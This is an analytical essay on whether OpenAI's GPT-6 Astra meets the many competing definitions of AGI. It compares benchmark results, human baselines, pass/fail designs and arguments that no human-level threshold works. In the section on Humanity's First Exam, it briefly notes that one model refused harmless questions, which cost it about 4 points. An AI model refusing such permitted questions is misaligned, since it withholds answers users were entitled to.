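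A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

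In that interview, he came closest to defining AGI when he described a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, that difference could change the score by up to ten points out of 100.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the same day as Huang's post,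 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns in a published essay.

Huang's financial interest is a reason to want a standard that others can check, though it doesn't make him wrong. His own standard has also changed. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that in 2024 he said that if AGI meant passing almost any exam written for people, AI might get there within five years. By March 2026 he was saying that AGI had already been achieved. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that he thought an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. AI still had trouble running small companies. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened well before Astra came out, so it is evidence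 about the March claim only.

AGI Society found that neither statement gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web partly contradicts this, reporting that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase leaves much undefined. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and with which tools.

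### The replies

Gary Marcus said on launch day that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He was impressed that it built explicit models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but said the key question was how robust that ability is. His reply to Huang three days later was harsher. The research and consulting firm Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester also thought Huang's post sounded like marketing, but agreed that AGI had arrived, in a "barely competent" form.

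The academics objected on different grounds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra matched all human mental abilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. This standard is demanding, since a single failure would rule a system out. Johnson did not think Astra had achieved AGI either, but her reason was that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If she is right, neither a few failed tasks nor a higher score would settle the matter.

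Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did faster what he could already do, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is a strange reason to deny that a system has human-level intelligence, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would surely qualify. The relevant measure is how much of his work Astra can't do, and he mentioned creativity as a gap. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less than they do. His standard is close to Chollet's, and a system couldn't meet it through skill alone.

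Huxiu's article argues more generally that the dispute would have ended if a system had really crossed the threshold. As evidence, it cites three OpenAI executives who gave different answers about how close the company was. But people who use different definitions of AGI would still disagree about a system that met only some of them. The dispute is therefore better evidence that there is no single threshold than that Astra is below it.

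### The earlier claims

Serious people had declared earlier AIs to be AGI before Astra. In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based this claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering language makes an unlimited range of tasks possible.

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego made a more detailed case in a comment in *Nature*. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (a different Bergen from the one who ran the Turing test experiments). Their standard was breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with real depth in each. An article by the university's Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence:

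- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly anyone reaches it. They also don't require perfection, a body or a humanlike way of thinking. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

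The comparison with people strengthens the case that AGI had arrived because critics can't demand more of a machine than of a person, but it is also the weak point because the same achievement can imply less about a machine's other abilities. An olympiad medal is good evidence of general intelligence in a teenager because a teenager who wins one can almost certainly also remember yesterday's lesson and learn a new bus route. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so a medal supports a much narrower conclusion about a language model.

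If Chen and colleagues were right, AGI existed at least seven months before Huang announced it, and Astra was an improvement on existing AGI.

### The AGI Society report

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published its report on 10 September. The society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, without choosing a definition itself, and the evidence was uneven.

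**Tests with direct results** were mostly recent benchmarks. ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 independently, and OpenAI reported most of the other results itself. Besides its near-perfect score in advanced mathematics, Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office processes. 吴 concludes that Astra does best when the rules are clear and a computer can check the answer. That fits Marcus's expectation, but percentages from different tests are hard to compare, and without a human baseline it is unclear whether an office worker would score higher than 41.4 percent.

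**Tests with evidence only from earlier GPT models** include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The test made more sense for programs whose rules people had written by hand. Leon Bergen says of today's language models that "we do not understand why we were successful", so their designers could rarely explain in detail anything the models write. Nearly every language model therefore passes unless the test is read more strictly.

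Nobody appears to have run the coffee test, the robot student test or the Piaget-MacGyver Room on Astra. In the last of these, a system must solve whatever problem a tester builds from a room's contents. All three tests involve acting in an unfamiliar place, so a developer can't run them by sending a model a file of questions. The existing results therefore mostly cover the abilities that are easiest to test.

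### Why results from different models don't add up

An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof. Had Astra produced it, the proof would have been the best single argument for Brockman's claim. AGI Society therefore warned against attributing the proof to Astra.

For example, suppose a definition requires eight passes out of ten. A company has one model that passes the first four tests and another that passes the next four. The company can truthfully announce that its AI has passed eight, but neither model has passed more than half the required number, and neither could do a job that needs one ability from each set.

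The company could connect the two models and sell them as one product. The combination might well deserve to pass, but someone would have to test it, because new failures can appear when one model's output becomes the other's input. For instance, the first model might leave out an assumption, and the second might fail to detect the omission.

The name "Astra" covers more than one system. Forlini reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but that the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. Morris and colleagues would still count the ability, since they think a demonstration is enough, whereas a test of the public version would record a failure.

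### Astra's results under each definition

In the table, "not tested" means that nobody appears to have published the result that the definition calls for.

| Definition | Threshold | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Does things nobody directly trained it to do | Works out unfamiliar games; 2023 chatbots already qualified | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | Expert-level results in several fields | 97.6% on very hard mathematics; earlier models already qualified | Met |
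| Levels of AGI, level 1 | At least equal to an unskilled person at most tasks | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 | Met |
| Levels of AGI, level 2 | At least the median skilled adult on most mental tasks | No agreed list of tasks | Not tested |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | All four tests | No qualifying run of the Atari game | Not tested |
| Metaculus, general AI | All four tests | No model car, no two-hour Turing test | Not tested |
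| Coffee test | Makes coffee in an unfamiliar home | None | Not tested |
| Robot student test | Earns a degree as human students do | None | Not tested |
| Employment test | Does the jobs people ordinarily do for pay | No body, so no physical jobs | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Marcus credits it with two at most | Not met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, with or without Fourati's formula | 100% on all ten abilities | No full set of scores; nothing on the memory tests | Not tested |
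| Google DeepMind's cognitive profile | None set; reports ten percentiles | No profile | Not tested |
| ARC Prize | Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently | 99.9% with the adapter, 62.7% in the standard harness | Not met |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No GDPval result | Not tested |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | A similar work test, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | No published assessment | Not tested |
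| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Employers unknowingly hire it for half of all jobs, weighted by pay | None | Not tested |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Does days of surprise work as well as a skilled person | None | Not tested |
| Mollick | As good as most experts at most intellectual computer work | Below Epoch AI's staff standard on every task, but only one employer | Not tested |

Astra clearly meets three of the 18 standards, but older models had already met all three, so none of them makes September 2026 the date when AGI arrived. Huang can be right about the timing only if Astra is the first system to meet one of the 12 untested standards, or a standard that he has not described.

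The "not met" for ARC Prize is debatable. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra fell well short. A reader who thinks the adapter is the fairer setup would change the verdict to "not tested", because success at one set of games can't show that a system could acquire every human skill.

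The most surprising gap in the evidence concerns OpenAI's own definition. The company had used GDPval to compare earlier models with professionals, but it published no such comparison for Astra, according to an October 2026 article on the news site EconoTimes. A high score wouldn't have been enough, since the Charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous". Huxiu reports that Astra can complete 12 hours of work by itself with a 50 percent success rate, but only 70 minutes of work with an 80 percent success rate. An employer who wanted the higher rate would have to check on Astra several times a day.

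### The stronger models of November

GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are stronger models, but their published results don't clearly change any other verdict in the table to "met". Both scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, so the gap that counted against GPT-6 Astra in September is smaller but remains. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff on any task. The largest change is in Mollick's row, since he rates Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI.

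Most of the untested rows are still untested because nobody has run those tests on the newer models. The September evidence doesn't automatically carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a different model from GPT-6 Astra despite the similar name. A tester would have to start the table again for the new model.

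## What lists of tests and comparisons with people each gain and lose

For 12 of the 18 definitions, nobody had published the results needed to judge GPT-6 Astra. Even if someone did, results from skill lists would mean something different from results of comparisons with people.

### What a fixed list can settle

A list is much easier to apply. Two people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether a robot finished the car. They can also read the rules years before any system attempts the task, so neither can change the standard to suit the result. This works only if the rules stay the same, but a later copy of the question left out the minimum score that Barnett's list set for each MMLU subject.

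A profile of test scores is harder to interpret because the tests use different scales. The OECD chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* gives the example of 90 percent on a photo-labeling test, 72 percent on a test of ambiguous pronouns and 570 points in Pac-Man, three scores that have no meaningful average.

Percentiles put the results on a common scale, but they depend on how much people's scores differ. Nearly all adults can read a clock, so a system that misreads one clock in 20 might rank near the bottom of the sample. On a vocabulary test, where adults' scores vary widely, the same share of mistakes could put it near the top.

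The biggest weakness of a published list is that developers can train for it. The OECD chapter recommends testing abilities instead of tasks because success at one task reveals little about others. But developers can train for ability tests too, and researchers have built programs that excelled at IQ tests and could do nothing else. A profile is harder to game mainly because its makers use many tasks and keep them private, which the makers of a list could also do.

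Lists also become outdated as their tests fall out of use. The Loebner Prize ended, and developers mostly stopped reporting APPS scores. A profile can remain usable after losing any one test because testers can write a new one for the same ability, such as memory, but someone has to keep paying them to do it.

### Near misses and lucky passes

Pass-or-fail lists treat near misses as failures, a problem universities also face with exams in several parts. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* describes *conjunctive* scoring, which requires a student to pass every part, and *compensatory* scoring, which lets a good result in one part make up for a bad one in another. Health care educators often prefer conjunctive scoring, but compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable in statistical analyses.

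A system that must pass every test on a list can fail through bad luck, even if it is good enough on all of them. Suppose its true ability is slightly above the pass mark on each of four tests, and it has an 80 percent chance of passing each one. If the errors are independent, it will pass all four only 41 percent of the time. If the testers average the four scores instead, the lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out, and it will pass about 95 percent of the time. The Metaculus lists require a pass on every test.

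Averaging makes the opposite mistake, passing a system that should fail, more likely. A system that does very well on three tests and very badly on the fourth could pass easily. GPT-5, for example, scored a total of 57 despite a zero for storing memories. Exam boards have to decide which mistake is worse. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* points out that a wrongly failed medical student loses time, while a wrongly passed one may endanger patients, yet exam researchers rarely check how reliable the pass/fail decision is.

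A profile puts off this decision, but the problem comes back as soon as someone needs a yes or no.

### When "human-level" is both true and false

Suppose an AI answers 60 out of 100 questions about medicines correctly. The average adult gets 40, a new pharmacy graduate gets 75 and an experienced hospital pharmacist gets 95. Whether the AI has passed human level in pharmacy depends on which of these people it is compared with.

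Both statements are incomplete because neither says which people the AI is compared with. Someone deciding whether to ask the AI or a brother-in-law about a headache should compare the AI with the average adult. A hospital considering replacing its pharmacist with the AI should compare it with that pharmacist, who makes five mistakes where the AI makes 40. The OECD chapter calls the human average a misleading threshold for "human-level performance".

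Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 exceptional mathematics students and subject experts worked in eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, solved 22 percent of them. The average team solved 19 percent and the eight teams combined solved 35 percent, so the model scored above one human baseline and below another.

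Neither baseline is quite fair. The 35 percent figure is based on eight human attempts at each question, while the model had only one. The 19 percent figure is probably too low, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields. The competition also had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the 19 percent rose to about 30 and the 35 percent to about 52. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37 percent, and it had scored 19 percent on the full benchmark, so the adjustment may not be sound.

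The same afternoon's work therefore produced four human baselines between 19 and 52 percent. Newer models score far above all four, but a benchmark in a field where AI is weaker could have the same problem. The participants were also chosen for exceptional mathematical ability, and most adults would probably solve none of the questions.

### How researchers collect human baselines

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, another 28 gave one without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) cites a claim of better-than-human image classification that was based on a comparison with one person.

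Psychologists have long relied too heavily on participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns that people from these countries also contribute a disproportionate share of the text that AI models learn from. A model might therefore match an American baseline but do worse against an Indonesian one. The representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would still need a stated country and language.

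Many studies recruit through websites where people do small tasks for pay. This is quick, but some participants click through without reading. Cowley and colleagues recommend including a few questions with obvious answers to catch these participants, and running a small pilot to find confusing instructions. They also say members of the research team shouldn't take the test.

Testing a handful of people can show that a task is possible, but placing a system within the human range takes a larger sample. If a system is really at the median, a sample of 100 people will usually place it between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and a sample of 1,000 between about the 47th and 53rd.

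On SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tests from 2019, AI systems beat the human scores on six of ten tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers calculated those human scores in different ways. They averaged the scores of individuals for one task and took the majority answer of several people for most of the others.

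Whether human level means people's average score or the score of their majority answer can change the result of a comparison. Suppose five people each answer 80 percent of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average is 80 percent, but their majority answer is right 94 percent of the time. An AI that scored 88 percent would be above human level by the first measure and below it by the second. People and AI systems may also answer different numbers of questions. On one SuperGLUE task, the people answered only 3 percent of the questions that the AI systems did.

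Hourly pay for people doing the SuperGLUE tasks ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 where the researchers disclosed it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay helps explain why people did so much worse than machines on the lowest-paid task. In Epoch AI's mathematics competition, the top three teams won prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150. METR paid its software testers bonuses for finishing tasks and for being faster than others.

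Kang and colleagues measured how much test conditions, such as viewing time, matter. They gave people 960 two-choice questions about images, such as where an object is. In one condition, participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked.

People were right 67 percent of the time after a glimpse and 81 percent of the time when they could search. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat those who could search. On one of the experiment's ten benchmarks, human accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across conditions.

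Even with unlimited time, participants in the experiment didn't always match published human scores. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, they reached 61 percent at best, compared with the published 99 percent, perhaps because they saw each picture at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in.

Comparisons with people differ in the tools they allow. Epoch AI's mathematicians could use the internet and write programs but couldn't use generative AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 paid participants could use both the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. That may suit a study of how people and AI can work together, but it would be a poor measure of people by themselves, because the AI being tested would partly be compared with another AI.

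The OECD chapter argues instead that people should be allowed to use tools in these comparisons. They already write with spell checkers and find their way with phones, so a test without tools measures an unrealistic situation. This is a good argument for tests of workplace performance. But if people always get the newest AI tools, a system can hardly outperform them, since they can submit the system's own answers. So a definition of AGI needs at least one baseline in which people work without AI.

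METR's estimates of how long software tasks take come only from people who finished them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses 286 successful attempts out of about 460, leaving out failures and attempts with other problems. A "four-hour task" therefore takes four hours for a professional who can do it. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar bias, since its baseline for each level leaves out people who gave up.

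A human baseline can also be wrong because the benchmark's official answers are wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, their answers matched the official ones 70 percent of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched only 45 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

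One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The answer key classes it as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model that scored 95 percent on this test would predict the key better than most people, but it might not be any better at recognizing support.

Several groups have written rules for describing a human baseline. *BetterBench* (2024) scores a benchmark's description from 0 to 15 and gives full marks only if it includes a human score and explains how researchers obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, also requires the uncertainty in the human score and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. Kang and colleagues would add the time allowed, the screen, the number of people per question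 and how often they agreed.

Full reporting of a human baseline lets a reader see what "human" meant in the comparison, though it doesn't make a weak baseline strong. A skill list mostly avoids the need for a human baseline, but it may be based on a wrong guess about what people can do.

### Ceiling and floor

Most benchmarks measure something close to a system's *ceiling*, which is the best it can do on some attempt. A person who relies on the system for payroll cares more about its *floor*, which is what it can do every time.

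Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tried to measure both with questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four questions, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then calculated the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, would all be right.

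| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right on all 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 percent on single tries but averaged 86 percent when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29 points behind on the second. (Refusals to answer harmless questions account for about 4 points of its shortfall.)

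If GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were spread randomly, its single-try score would imply about a 59 percent chance of getting all 16 right. Its actual result was much better because its mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions it sometimes got right. More attempts, or a vote among several answers, could fix some of the mistakes on questions it sometimes got right, but none on those it always got wrong.

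About three-quarters of the wrong answers were visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In 8 percent, the model answered a more familiar question than the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

These percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately concentrated the exam on models' weaknesses by keeping a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong. They also removed questions that fewer than three out of four people could answer.

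Four people answered each question in the final set of original questions, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and individuals were right 91 percent of the time. The best models scored higher than that on single tries, even though the exam was designed to expose models' weaknesses.

Nobody measured whether people are more consistent than models. If mistakes were random, a person who scores 91 percent would have only about a 21 percent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. The real chance is probably higher, since someone who can count the mugs once can usually do it again. The exam shows that models are unreliable, but researchers would need to test people repeatedly too to find out whether models are less reliable than people.

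People and models also did badly on different questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the tasks people did best and the models did worst. A skill list filled with tasks that impress people will therefore tend to miss a machine's weak points. A profile can cover them if it includes easy tasks, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

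Either approach could measure the floor of a system's performance over repeated attempts. A list of tests has to specify how many attempts count and how many must succeed. With a pass mark of 95 percent, for example, GPT-6 Astra would pass this exam when scored on single tries but fail when scored on 16. A profile can report two scores for each ability, but the people in the sample would also have to repeat tasks.

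### Leaked and worn-out tests

If a model passes a test on a list because it trained on the questions (contamination), and a forecasting site settles its forecast on that basis, the mistake may be permanent. In a profile of ten scores, a leaked reasoning test would inflate only one, and testers could correct it the next year. But the leak would also make the comparison with people unfair, since the people in the sample had never seen the questions.

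Saturation affects the two approaches differently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. The share was 43 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

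A list of tests still works after saturation, because a pass mark only has to separate systems that meet the standard from those that don't. However, developers lose interest in running a test once many models have passed it. In a profile, once two models beat everyone in the human sample, their percentiles no longer show which is better. This matters to a researcher tracking progress but not to someone who only wants to know whether a model has passed the median.

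To guard against contamination, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Keeping questions private is less useful against saturation, because models can get better at a type of task without seeing the test. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, so this is weak evidence.

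Secrecy also creates problems. Outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes, and somebody has to pay for the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 questions used for testing in the hardest tier, along with their solutions, and that Epoch held back the other 20. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the 28, but a cautious reader would look first at results on the other 20. A test that small is imprecise. A model that solved eight of the 20 would score 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

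Testers can also replace the questions regularly. Each new version of a profile needs a new human baseline, and ARC Prize had to pay 486 people to try its games. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable unless testers keep some questions in both versions or run the old models again. Declerck and colleagues warn that the test may fill up with rare cases if testers write new questions specifically to defeat the latest model. Replacing questions also gives up one of the main advantages of a list, because people can't read next year's questions before they sign a contract.

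### Designs in between

One compromise is a profile with a minimum score for every ability. In the earlier example, a system slightly above the pass mark passed all four tests 41 percent of the time, and its average score passed 95 percent of the time. If the testers required an average above the pass mark and a minimum on each test of one typical measurement error below the mark, the same system would pass about 86 percent of the time. A system that was hopeless at a single test would almost always fail.

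This is probably the best simple rule for turning a profile into a verdict, and it is easier to explain than Fourati's coherence score. Using the lowest score alone would be simpler still, but Fourati points out that the result would then change only when the weakest ability improved. A developer could double a system's reasoning score without changing the result if reasoning was not its weakest ability.

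Choosing the minimums is the hard part. A minimum for hearing would exclude a deaf professor, and a low minimum for memory might admit a system that forgets most of what its user said. Testers would have to argue for each minimum separately, which takes longer than choosing a single rule, but they would at least be arguing about something specific, such as how much a system must remember after two days.

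Another compromise is to keep the tasks fixed but let the tests change, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. A leaked or saturated test then does little harm, because the tester can switch to the best evaluation available at the time.

A drawback of this design is that two scores may not be comparable. If one tester gave a model 57 in 2025 and another gave its successor 75 in 2028, a difference in the difficulty of the tests might explain part of the change. Testers could address this by publishing exactly what they used and by regrading the older model with the new tests, if it still runs. The design works well for tracking progress but is risky for a contract, because each side would favor the evaluation that suited it.

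The OECD chapter describes a third option, called *sandbox evaluation*. Developers get an environment in which they can train their system as much as they like, but they don't see the test tasks until training is over. The Animal-AI Olympics worked this way, with tasks based on experiments in animal intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 is similar, with public games for practice and private ones for the score. This method keeps the rules fixed and the test tasks secret, but a developer may still build a system that is good only in that environment.

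The two approaches can also be used in sequence. Testers could start with a short list of demanding tasks and run a full profile only on systems that pass, say, six of eight. They would not have to profile every new model, and the profile would reveal whether a developer had trained a system for the list. But this method would miss a dangerous or important system that failed the list for a trivial reason, such as having no robot hand.

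### Matching the design to the purpose

People who use a definition of AGI for different purposes can tolerate different flaws in it. The parties to a contract need a result they can't easily dispute, even if it matches the ordinary meaning of AGI only roughly. Microsoft and OpenAI eventually chose fixed dates, which are even harder to dispute. Forecasters also need fixed rules, but they can accept a slow or expensive test if someone is certain to run it. Researchers need to see where a system is weak, but they don't need a verdict on whether it is AGI.

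Regulators have a different problem, because a system can be dangerous without being general. A model might have no long-term memory but know more about making nerve agents than most chemists. A rule based on the model's lowest score would exempt it, and a rule based on its average score might too. A high score on any one dangerous ability should be enough to trigger the rule, and the model should be compared with experts in that field. A bill that refers only to human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" doesn't meet either requirement.

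Some critics reject every human-level threshold, but people who need one for a particular purpose could start from these designs:

| Purpose | Suitable design | What the rules should add |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A short skill list, with a fixed date as a fallback | A named referee, the permitted harness and the number of attempts |
| Forecast | A skill list that stays unchanged once forecasting begins | Who will run the tests, and what happens if one disappears |
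| Research | A full profile with private, regularly renewed tests | Shared questions between versions, and a large human sample that takes each new version |
| Regulation | A separate threshold for each ability that matters, with no averaging | A named human group, independent testers and a measure of consistency |

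## The argument that no human-level threshold can define AGI

Some critics reject "human-level" as a standard for AGI, however careful the rules. Contracts and forecasts usually both rely on that standard, even if they need different tests. The critics argue that generality has no meaning until someone chooses a set of tasks, that human intelligence isn't general, or that those who use the term AGI benefit from keeping it vague.

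### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) treats AGI as a mathematical property that an agent has only relative to a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing, time and other resources. Majumdar sets nine conditions, including breadth, learning that transfers between tasks, and accurate confidence. The breadth condition requires the agent to reach a pass mark on nearly all tasks drawn at random.

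Whether an agent meets these conditions depends on how often each task comes up. To prove this, Majumdar takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. The agent passes a test made up only of the first task and fails a test made up only of the second. Majumdar assumes that the agent is better at some tasks than others, and that the pass mark falls between its scores on the two tasks.

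Nobody would use a single task to test generality, so this proof is less damaging than it sounds. But sensible tests can also give conflicting results, because they can mix tasks in different proportions and it is hard to say which mix is right. Suppose a definition requires 95 percent overall, and a system succeeds at 98 percent of office tasks and 40 percent of household tasks. If household tasks make up 5 percent of the test, the system scores 95.1 percent and passes. If they make up 10 percent, it scores 92.2 percent and fails.

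Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can reverse the verdict, because a tester can give more weight to any task the agent fails. But the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If the permitted rate is 5 percent, giving 6 percent of the test to a task that the agent always fails disqualifies any agent. A smaller change works only on an agent already near the limit. An agent that fails 4.5 percent of tasks would lose its status after a change of about half a percent, whereas one that fails 1 percent could keep it after a change of 4 percent. Testers can address this sensitivity by reporting how far above the threshold a system is.

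A theorem about robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar's condition permits performance to drop on some share of tasks when their details change, but the proof counts any drop as a violation. A system that did worse on 1 percent of tasks when the questions were reworded would still meet a condition that permitted drops on 5 percent.

The result counts much more strongly against requiring an agent to do well under every possible mix of tasks, a standard no person could meet. The agent's guaranteed score would be its score on its worst task, because a tester could choose a test that contained only that task.

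### Whether anyone can certify AGI

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI in general. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about programs that analyze other programs. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever print the word "hello". The same holds for any other property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack.

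To apply the theorem, Majumdar assumes that some agents count as AGI and others don't, and that the certifier works from an agent's code and must never be wrong about any possible agent. An AI also could not meet this standard when judging itself or its successors, so Majumdar calls plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly "ill-posed" if they depend on such a certificate.

Practical testing is much easier because a tester usually has one system and can run it instead of reading its code. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out establishing facts about a particular program, and its proof depends on programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If a definition has a finite list of tasks with time limits, a tester can run them all, or run a random sample to get an estimate if there are too many. A system that fails 10 of 1,000 randomly sampled tasks almost certainly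 fails fewer than 5 percent overall. An AI could test its successor in the same way and, like a human tester, would sometimes be wrong.

Majumdar argues that no finite sample can show, for every mix of tasks, whether a system fails more often than permitted. This is true of borderline systems, since no practical test could distinguish a failure rate of 4.99 percent from one of 5.01 percent. But the proof uses a much easier case, comparing a mix that never includes a task the system fails with one that includes it more often than the permitted failure rate. If that task made up 6 percent of the second mix, a random sample of 100 tasks would miss it only about once in 500 tries.

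The part of the argument that holds up is the requirement to state the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the resources before calling a system AGI. OpenAI's Charter and the bill before Congress do not specify most of these. The Metaculus lists mostly meet the requirement because they state their tasks, even though other lists would lead to different conclusions about whether a system is AGI.

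### Are people general?

Majumdar adds that people are a poor standard because their abilities reflect the narrow circumstances in which they live. This is the main argument of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

In their view, evolution specialized people for survival. Walking feels easy because it mattered to our ancestors, but it is difficult for computers, which can easily play chess, a game people find hard. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, looks brilliant only compared with other people, since it isn't especially hard to write a program that beats him.

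In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these. They argue that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems, and feel general because they don't notice the rest.

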